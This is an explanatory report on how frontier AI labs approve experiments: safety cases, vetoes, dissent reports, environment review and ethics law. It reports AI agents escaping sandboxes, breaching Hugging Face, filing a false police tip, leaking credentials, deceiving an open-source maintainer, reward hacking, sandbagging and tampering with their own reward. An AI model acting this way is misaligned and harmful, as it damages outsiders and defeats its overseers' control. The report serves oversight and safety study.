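# Authorising experiments on frontier AI models: review, model identity, stop conditions and limits on claims

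## What is approved when an experiment on a frontier model is approved

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers experiment on them from early in training until long after public release, and outsiders, from government institutes to university groups, also experiment on them. For some years, most attention went to decisions about whether to release a model. During 2026, attention moved to the experiments because agents (models that act over many steps through software tools) attacked real companies and people during tests.

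A *run* is one execution of an experiment on a model. It may be an evaluation, which measures how the model behaves, or a stretch of training, which changes the model. An *authorisation gate* is a requirement that named people or checks approve a run before it starts. The *submission* is the moment the operator sends an approved run to the model, after which nobody can change the run.

Approval has to settle in advance whatever matters about the run, and the model's name covers very little of that. A developer saves the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) many times during training, and one saved set, called a *checkpoint*, may behave quite differently from the next. During a test, the model also works through a *harness*, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. It usually runs inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that should limit what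 it can reach. A new tool in the harness or a gap in the sandbox may let the same checkpoint do things it could not do before.

### Kinds of run, and what can go wrong in them

In a capability evaluation, testers measure what a model can do, especially where its skill could help someone cause mass harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on industry practice, describes novices working through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. The difference in their success measures what the model contributes. The common failure in these evaluations is a misleading score. A model may do badly because it refuses the questions, because it deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), or because the testers used a checkpoint from too early in training for the benchmark to be informative. A developer that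 trusts the low score may leave out safeguards that the model needs.

Even a routine evaluation can affect the outside world if the model has a live browser. Anthropic disclosed a batch of such cases in October 2026, summarised in The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In one run, a Claude model submitted a police tip form containing invented information. The tip ended up as spam and went no further, but no one at Anthropic had meant to involve the police in a test.

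Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do, for example whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its instructions. Their results are especially fragile because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

For some tests the developer supplies a model with *reduced safeguards*, without some of the filters that protect its public version. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, explains that a test should approximate what a determined adversary could extract, so the testers use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Testers may also receive unfinished models. According to an account of GPT-4o's testing in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, outside red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) worked for several months before launch with versions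 from different stages of training and safety work.

A model in this condition may produce dangerous material on request, and the people running the test have fewer protections left if something else fails. In July 2026, an OpenAI test ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI ran the models without their usual guardrails because it intended them to stay in a sandbox, but they got out through a software vulnerability.

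Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding what it achieves on tasks. An RL run can cause the same damage outside the laboratory as an evaluation, because the model acts through tools in both. An RL run also changes the model's weights, which adds a further risk. If the tasks reward the model for getting round a restriction, it learns to get round restrictions, and whatever the developer builds from that checkpoint can inherit the behaviour. Anthropic found that some of its own training environments did this and, The Tribune reports, is removing or repairing them.

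Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave on purpose, for example to lie when given a certain phrase, to test whether a detection method can find the fault or further training can remove it. One danger is that the faulty model, or its weights, leaves the study. A less obvious danger is that researchers draw false conclusions, because a planted fault may be easier to find, or harder to remove, than one that arose by itself.

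Outside researchers experiment on deployed models through an interface, and often need little more than an account to begin. They may not know exactly which version of the model they are testing, which weakens any claim about it. Their findings can also be dangerous. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested ChatGPT Agent after its release. The CAISI team combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack on the agent itself, and this worked about half the time. Until OpenAI fixed the product, an attacker could have used the same method to control the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

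### Permission to release and permission to experiment

A release decision settles who may use a model and under which protections, typically for an open-ended period and for purposes that nobody can list. Permission to experiment covers one version of a model, in one setting, for a set number of runs. Neither permission implies the other. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pressed ahead with tasks without asking the user. The company still hoped to carry out further RL runs on the same base model. Cancelling the release did not settle whether those runs should go ahead, or under what conditions.

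The second kind of permission is easy to overlook because the usual terms, development and deployment, don't clearly cover evaluations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, defines development as designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, and deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to real-world tasks.

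Early safety frameworks centred on release, which made sense at the time because the main worry was malicious users, who need access to a model to misuse it. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it had until then drawn confidence from its models' limitations, since even without safeguards they were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If a model is that limited, testing it in a laboratory cannot cause severe harm either, so the developer can leave the hard questions until launch.

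*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, nine contain conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight contain conditions for halting development. The UK government's early guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, asked companies to be ready to pause development or deployment if safeguards were missing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management work before the final training run, partly because it is less of a burden then. But these commitments concern whether a company may continue developing a model. Approval of a single experiment is not among the nine elements identified in the twelve-company comparison.

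OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets some requirements that apply before release. A model at the High capability level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it and security controls while developing it. A model at the Critical level could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans". In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. Such a model could cause harm without a malicious customer. The framework mentions OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible targets and calls for protection against misaligned models and hostile insiders as well as outside attackers. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified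 what safeguards would suffice at the Critical level.

OpenAI's framework still falls short of a process for approving experiments. It applies to "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, although OpenAI may also assess a checkpoint during development if it forecasts severe risk. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover lesser harms. Even so, a company could comply fully with the framework and start a test that ends with a break-in at another firm.

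*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face breach to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw messages. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, lists the decisions that staff made around the breach, none of which was about release: how to test a model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, what to do on finding that models were coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume.

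After July, OpenAI began to make such decisions separately. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped research workloads in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. By late October, OpenAI said it used safety cases to decide "whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed securely", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI also required its Astra model to undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

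### One run from request to archive

Suppose a developer's security team wants to know whether an unreleased checkpoint can break into a simulated company network and copy a protected file. The team writes down the question and the decision that depends on the answer. People outside the team review the request, and at least one of them needs the power to refuse it. If the run could affect participants or bystanders, an ethics committee or a law may impose further conditions.

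The approval names the exact checkpoint, the configuration of the harness and the person who will operate it, so that nobody can reuse the approval for a stronger model. Before the run, someone tests the sandbox by trying to break out of it. The team fixes the scope, meaning the targets, actions and network access open to the run. It also commits to a number of attempts and to the few technical failures that would justify a repeat. The team lists conclusions that the result could not support. For example, success against a simulated network with no defenders would not show that the model could beat a defended one. The team also names the events that will stop the run and the person who may restart it.

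The run is then submitted and carried out. Afterwards, a custodian stores the transcripts, which are full records of what the model read, wrote and did, and controls who may see them.

The parts of this sequence come from different sources. Some are documented practice, such as OpenAI's review of individual workloads. Others are recommendations, such as tamper-proof storage of transcripts, which appears in OpenAI's September guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that these guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. Fixing the number of attempts and the rules for repeats beforehand is borrowed from fields such as clinical trials.

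No published form found so far contains all of these parts. One may yet appear, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes proposals that OpenAI's leaders published around the start of December 2026, under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a capability threshold. The proposals do not supply such a form. Their requirement applies to models rather than individual runs, so a company could meet it once and then carry out thousands of runs.

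### Preventing harm and protecting the result

An authorisation gate is meant to prevent harm to the developer and to people and systems outside the experiment, and to protect the validity of the result, so that a score means what readers will take it to mean. A run can satisfy either purpose and fail the other. For example, a test in a perfectly sealed sandbox may harm no one, but its result is invalid if the model refused every question and the testers recorded the refusals as inability.

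The same precaution often helps with both safety and measurement. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models to compare an existing cyber range, a network built to imitate real systems, with a new one. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that one agent left account credentials on the public internet, and that agents in later runs found and used them. This was a safety failure and also a measurement problem, because comparing the two ranges depends on every agent starting from the same position, and agents that inherited another's accounts did not.

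The same evaluation shows the two purposes in conflict. AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could find and use their own tools, as a real attacker would. It also had the cyber classifiers, which filter out misuse, switched off to measure the models' underlying ability. Both choices made the test more informative, but in 10 of the 122 runs an agent acted against real targets. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project, using false identities to win over the maintainer. The three breaches that Anthropic had disclosed a few days earlier had a different cause. As Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) explains, a misconfiguration gave internet access to models that had been told in their prompts that they had none. Better checks could have caught that mistake, whereas AISI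 gave its agents access deliberately, for a reason that a competent reviewer might well have accepted.

Without the internet connection, AISI would have tested an attacker with fewer resources than a real one has, and a low score would have been less reassuring. OpenAI has since tried to keep some of the realism with an "offline world", a stored copy of web material that agents can search and browse without touching live sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". This is plausible for tasks that consist of looking things up, but less so for testing whether an agent will deceive a stranger, because a stored page cannot reply.

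When Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations in October, it moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others, losing measurements it had previously thought worth having. OpenAI will keep the internet out of frontier training until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

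## How developers review a run and who can refuse it

When a developer experiments on an unreleased model, the people who could refuse the run usually work for the developer. The value of their review depends on what they can see and what happens to them if they refuse. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for such reviews of frontier RL runs.

### OpenAI's steps for a frontier training run

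Under OpenAI's guidelines, the team behind any frontier RL run must complete a *safety case* before starting or continuing it, according to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. Here it has to cover the training itself, the containment of the model and the monitoring of its actions.

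The team has to show that training does not reward the wrong behaviour. AI agents and human reviewers search the training data for tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and repair them. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to disguise it, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss what the model is doing.

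To contain the model, the team has to protect both the sandbox and the research infrastructure around it, and keep attacking them to find gaps. OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from frontier training runs as the attackers. Such a test is itself an experiment on a frontier model, so OpenAI wants a safety analysis before it. The team also needs a monitoring system that reliably catches known kinds of misbehaviour, with a deadline for answering urgent alerts and an automatic pause if nobody responds in time.

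Once the safety case is complete, a different team member looks for holes in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to it. thezvi lists this step as "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Without a dissent report, the leaders who review the run would see only evidence selected by people who want it to go ahead.

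The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run alone. The person who writes the dissent report has no veto in the reported procedure. If the leaders find the training team's response good enough, the run proceeds despite the dissent.

OpenAI also wants internal oversight bodies, such as its board-level Safety and Security Committee, to have access to the safety case, and auditors to have enough access to check it. Leaders responsible for a run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that their performance reviews would consider both. It also describes a requirement to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into training data or the grading of other models. Without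 this tracing, a mistaken approval could affect models that no one had reviewed alongside the faulty one.

OpenAI said in September that it was still putting these recommendations into practice, from the safety case to the performance reviews, and expected to revise them in the following weeks. At that date the guidelines described how OpenAI intended to approve runs, so any particular run may not have gone through every step.

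By November, OpenAI had built one part of the procedure into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that tracks work on OpenAI's research infrastructure. Researchers must link every job that involves agents to an approved safety case. This rule covers evaluations and data processing as well as RL, so it goes further than the September guidelines did. Control Room gives each job an identification number when the job starts, and the system that generates the model's output checks that number with Control Room to see whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, the jobs get no output.

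Having software check for approval makes it harder to forget approval or skip it under pressure. The software can confirm that someone has approved a safety case, but it cannot confirm that the review was good, or even whether the dissenter had a week or an afternoon to study the case. The rule as reported also leaves room for one safety case to cover many jobs. If later jobs use a stronger checkpoint or a new tool, the original argument may no longer apply.

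OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) adds a safety review each time a model advances from one stage to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, outsiders can use it. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring while it is unsure how the model will behave, and more on the model's alignment once the model has wider access.

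OpenAI uses the stage review to decide how widely it may use a model, after many research runs have taken place. The July attack on Hugging Face began in a test of unreleased models, when no one was asking to move them to a later stage. A stage review alone would therefore not have caught it, and runs within the research stage still depend on their safety cases. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, but this wording does not guarantee that either body will see a given decision.

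### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases come from industries in which an accident can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies them to the deployment of a whole AI system. A safety case for an experiment covers much less, such as one checkpoint making a fixed number of attempts in one sandbox.

A safety case consists of a claim about what will or will not happen, evidence in the form of test results, records and inspections, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. Suppose a security team wants an unreleased checkpoint to make 200 attempts to break into a simulated company network. The team might claim that the model will not affect any system outside the simulation without someone noticing in time to stop it. It argues that the sandbox will contain the model and that, if the sandbox fails, a monitor will end the run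 before any damage occurs. Its evidence is an inspection of the sandbox, 300 failed attempts by the same checkpoint to break out under supervision, and a test in which the monitor caught 95% of staged escapes.

The numbers are invented, but a reviewer could check a real claim stated this precisely in the same way. If the true chance of escape were 1% per attempt, the model would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 300 attempts, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. The 300 failures therefore can't comfortably rule out an escape rate of 1%. At that rate, 200 runs would produce two escapes on average. The monitor misses one escape in twenty, so each run would have a 0.05% chance of an escape that nobody notices in time. Over 200 runs, the chance of at least one such escape would be nearly 10%.

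A dissenter could argue that this estimate is too pessimistic, since a model told to attack a simulated network will not usually spend its time attacking the sandbox. She could also argue that it is too optimistic, because it multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if they are independent. A model skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in the sandbox may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor. In that case, the monitor's 95% success rate against staged escapes overstates its success against real ones. Either objection could change the decision, and the team can answer both with further tests.

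The main criticism of safety cases for AI is that they can't yet meet the standards of the industries they come from. OpenAI accepts much of this criticism, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

RL makes the difficulty worse because it changes the model while the safety case is in force, whereas a pump that passes its tests is still the same pump when it goes into service. Three hundred failed escape attempts by Monday's checkpoint are weaker evidence about Friday's checkpoint, and weaker still if the training in between rewarded skill at breaking into computers. Unlike a pump, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. In an interview that thezvi quotes, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's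 launch safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, described alignment as a science problem rather than an engineering one, because people do not yet know how to solve it, however hard they try.

thezvi also distrusts arguments that proceed by listing known risks. If the list is incomplete, a team can answer every item on it and still be wrong about the run. He thinks that OpenAI's full procedure, carried out in earnest, would be far better than what came before. He would still not accept it as a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

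These objections matter more for a long RL run with tools than for a short evaluation with fixed weights and no network connection. The claim about the evaluation is narrow and testers can check most of it directly, but the RL run needs a claim about a model that does not exist yet. Its safety case is mainly useful for stating the team's assumptions, so that someone else can challenge them and the team can revisit them when new evidence arrives.

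### Anthropic's check on training environments

OpenAI's vetoes apply to a run, while Anthropic has described an earlier approval step for the environments that go into its training runs. An RL environment consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and a rule for scoring the result. If the scoring rule is flawed, the model may find a way to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

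Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company had to rebuild its review of training environments. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training runs, and a human decided what to do about each one it flagged. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In February, it had already undone three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic also discovered that misconfigured software had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the model's reasoning.

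In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. It introduced a common specification for environments and rewards, and rebuilt the review process. The people who had built environments used the time to test and repair them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and receive a new certification before it could enter another training run.

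Re-certification guards against assuming that a repair worked because someone made it. A change that closes one loophole in a scoring rule may open another, and the person who made the change is poorly placed to notice because they have just convinced themselves that the task is now sound.

To find out how flawed environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments known to be open to reward hacking, either because a model had exploited them in an earlier run or because reviewers had found the weakness. The researchers then tested the model in simulations where another language model simulated every tool. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to others. It also tampered with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training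 nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, because the comparison with the earlier version isolates the effect of the training. It is weaker evidence of how much harm a small share of flawed environments does in an ordinary training mix, because all 80 environments were flawed. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, but offers this as a hypothesis.

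The rebuilt gate still let flawed environments through. In some cases the automated monitor correctly flagged an environment but a human reviewer dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic does not say why the reviewers made these mistakes. Reviewers who have seen many false alarms may come to expect another, and a high volume of flags leaves little time for each. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and hopes to make the monitor more precise with help from the people who build the environments.

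A mistake at this review step can affect more runs than mistakenly approving a single run, because an environment may be used in many of them. Anthropic could reasonably require more evidence to dismiss a flag than to uphold it. Wrongly upholding a flag leads to repairing or dropping a task that was fine, but wrongly dismissing one can teach the model to cheat, and the developer may not notice until late in training.

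After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained idle while they waited for a person to review them. Anthropic required approval before use for at least those environments.

### Who holds the decision at each company

Under OpenAI's older arrangement, its safety reviewers had no power to refuse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explained in April 2025 that the Safety Advisory Group evaluated safeguards and made recommendations, and management made the final decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* described the group at that time as a committee whose leadership rotated every year. OpenAI intended the rotation to combine continuity with fresh views.

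Since the vetoes of September 2026, a head of safety who objects to a frontier RL run no longer has to persuade the rest of management and can stop the run alone. But the veto holders named in the reports all belong to management, and the Safety Advisory Group is not among them.

OpenAI's other policies provide limited guidance on experiments. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting its main policy on severe risks, much of which dates from 2023. Until OpenAI finishes, its rules on who may approve what remain spread across that policy, a set of guidelines it is still introducing, and blog posts.

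Anthropic's public documents give more detail on who receives information than on who can refuse a run. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its safety goals, and shares the unredacted version with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it set up to oversee its mission. Sharing the roadmap with employees is useful because someone who knows the company's goals can point out when a run conflicts with them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, lists escalation to the board and the Trust in high-risk cases under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The comparison describes the policy as it stood in 2025, so it does not establish who decides under the current third version.

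Google DeepMind names its decision-makers more clearly, but for a different decision. According to the same comparison, when a model reaches an alert threshold, a corporate body such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves the response plan. The council therefore acts after a test has shown a worrying capability. A reader cannot tell from this arrangement who approved the test, or whether anyone outside the research team looked at it first.

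The comparison of twelve companies' safety policies described earlier includes Microsoft and Meta. Approval of individual experiments was not among the common elements it listed, although a company may still have an internal procedure for it. This gap matters at more than one developer. According to the New York Times investigation of OpenAI's security, Google and Meta have both disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems.

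### Reviewers who work to the developer's deadlines

A reviewer employed by the developer has a reason to approve a run. The company earns money by releasing models, a refused run may delay a release, and the reviewer's career depends on colleagues who want that release. These pressures can lead even an honest reviewer to give the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

OpenAI's record before July supports the worry. The two employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests told the Times that the company added no security measures in response. The Times also reports, citing employees, that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Neither role is among the veto holders named in reports of the September guidelines, although a security failure is one of the main ways a run can harm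 outsiders.

Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay published in the Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thought new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. In three and a half years, he wrote, he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted frontier laboratories to plan slowly and build in redundancy, so that one human error could not lead to disaster.

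OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Joshua Achiam, a current OpenAI employee, conceded that Robinson's central criticism was "substantial and correct". He thought that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth before safety. No court has yet tested that claim.

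Developers have, however, accepted expensive delays on the advice of their own staff. OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August, and Help Net Security reports that the tighter requirements for research environments brought significant costs and delays. The company also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But most of this followed a public attack on another firm, when carrying on would also have been costly. Anthropic's freeze in April is the better example because it came before the company had any such incident to explain.

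Yet Anthropic's care in the spring did not prevent the breaches it disclosed in July. By its own account, its work on containment and monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. Deadlines don't obviously explain this. The company closely watched training and its employees' use of agents, but paid less attention to tests running on other organisations' systems. A more independent reviewer would have helped only if those tests had come up for review.

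#### Vetoes

A veto lets one reviewer who sees a problem stop a proposal that the others would approve. If three reviewers each recognised half of all unsafe proposals and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss one unsafe proposal in eight. In practice their mistakes are related, because they read the same safety case and work towards the same release date, so all three would miss more than one in eight.

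The research lead's veto adds the least, since this person may be responsible for the run and has presumably decided that it is worth doing. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. A board member has less stake in an upcoming launch, and an engineer may know of a fault that the executives have not heard about. More harmless runs would be refused as a result, including safety research. A developer could limit these refusals by letting staff delay a run, rather than veto it, until a named body had answered their objection in writing.

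Outsiders would also need to know whether anyone uses the veto. Developers could publish a yearly count of runs approved, refused and sent back for changes, which would reveal little of commercial value. If reviewers refused nothing in a year of risky work, the public would have reason to ask why.

#### Separation of duties

Banks require one person to request a large payment and another to approve it. The same rule for experiments would have different people propose a run and judge it, and those people would report to different managers. OpenAI's dissent report partly follows this rule. Someone other than the writer of the safety case must write it, but the reported guidelines do not require that person to come from another department.

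OpenAI's structure may work against separating safety from research at senior levels. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the small newsletter aidatumpoint, reports that OpenAI merged the two in 2026 under Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer. The newsletter is a weak source on its own, but if the report is right, the safety teams answer to the person in charge of producing better models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

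The one real advantage of a merged department is that safety staff hear about a run while its design can still change. A separate department may receive a finished plan and have a day to object. Developers can keep that advantage by letting safety staff work alongside researchers while someone outside the research management chain decides the safety staff's promotion and pay.

Pay and promotion also matter for OpenAI's accountability rule. If leaders' performance reviews cover the safety case and the response to incidents, leaders have a reason to take both seriously, but also a reason to classify an incident as minor. The rule will work better if someone else decides how serious an incident was.

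A dissent report depends on someone being willing to write it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI answered that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

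It is unclear from the public record which account is right. In Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Even if OpenAI was right to act, employees who don't know what is allowed have a reason to keep their criticism mild. A written assurance that explicitly covers dissent reports, and specifies whom employees may consult when writing them, would remove some of that doubt with little effort.

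#### Outside assessors

Outside assessors do not depend on the developer for promotion. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

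The assessors can test a safety case well because they can examine checkpoints and training data that most critics never see. None of the reported agreements lets them refuse a run. If METR found the monitoring of a run inadequate, it could tell OpenAI's leaders and later the public, but those leaders would still decide whether to continue. The prospect of a critical report may make the leaders more careful, though it offers less protection against a run that goes wrong in its first week, long before any report appears.

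An outside veto would go further, but an assessor that depends on the developer for access, and perhaps for fees, may hesitate to use it. Few organisations have the expertise, and a developer with thousands of jobs to run could not wait for an outside decision on each. The developer could reserve the veto for a small class of runs, such as those with reduced safeguards and live internet access. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

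## What ethics committees and the law require

A developer's own reviewers judge runs under rules that the developer wrote. By contrast, a university or hospital in the United States must usually submit research on people to an *institutional review board* (IRB), a committee with legal authority to refuse it. The system dates from a 1974 law, which Congress passed after journalists revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis to study the disease.

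Before starting a study, a researcher sends the board a protocol describing what will happen to the participants, along with the consent form and any recruitment material. The institution first decides how much review the study needs. Some low-risk studies, such as many anonymous surveys, are exempt, and a single experienced member can approve certain others. The full board discusses the rest. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

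The board checks that the study exposes people to no unnecessary risk and that the remaining risk is reasonable given the likely benefits. It also reviews how the researchers choose participants, protect their privacy and obtain their consent. The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. University leaders may block a study that the board has approved, but may not allow one it has refused. Whoever writes OpenAI's dissent report has no power like the board's.

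Most IRB members work for the institution whose research they judge, so they face pressures similar to those on a developer's reviewers. For AI, a more serious limit is that the federal regulation tells boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. If a study pays twenty volunteers to help improve an agent that breaks into computers, the board considers what may happen to the volunteers, but it is not supposed to consider what criminals might later do with the agent.

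### Who counts as a human subject

IRBs apply the Common Rule, a regulation shared by the federal agencies that fund most research on people. Stanford University's *Human Subject* (2021) reproduces the rule's definition of a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator conducting research obtains information or biological samples. The investigator may intervene in the person's life or interact with them and then use or study the material collected, or may obtain, use or generate private information that identifies the person. According to Health Information & the Law, a reference site on US health law, intervention includes manipulating someone's environment as well as physical procedures. The work must also be research, which Marshall University, quoting the regulation, defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge".

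The security team that wants an unreleased checkpoint to attack a simulated company network does not need an IRB's approval, however dangerous the model may be. Only the testers take part, and all the information they gather is about the model. Most RL runs and alignment evaluations fall outside the definition for the same reason. A company might also argue that a test it runs only to decide whether to release a product is not research, since it is not meant to produce general knowledge.

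An experiment on a model counts as human subjects research once the researchers study how people respond to the model. Novices who work through a simulated biological attack with a model's help are human subjects. So are people who argue with a chatbot on a forum, believing it to be a person, while researchers record whether it changes their minds. The researchers are collecting information about these people and altering their environment through the chatbot's comments. An IRB can waive consent in such a study, but only if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also tell participants about the study afterwards.

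The words "about whom" in the US definition of a human subject leave out some of the people an agent can harm. In AISI's July evaluation, for example, an agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, but the testers were studying the agent. The US rule did not apply to AISI, which is a British body. If it had, a board reading the definition literally could have decided that the test had no human subjects.

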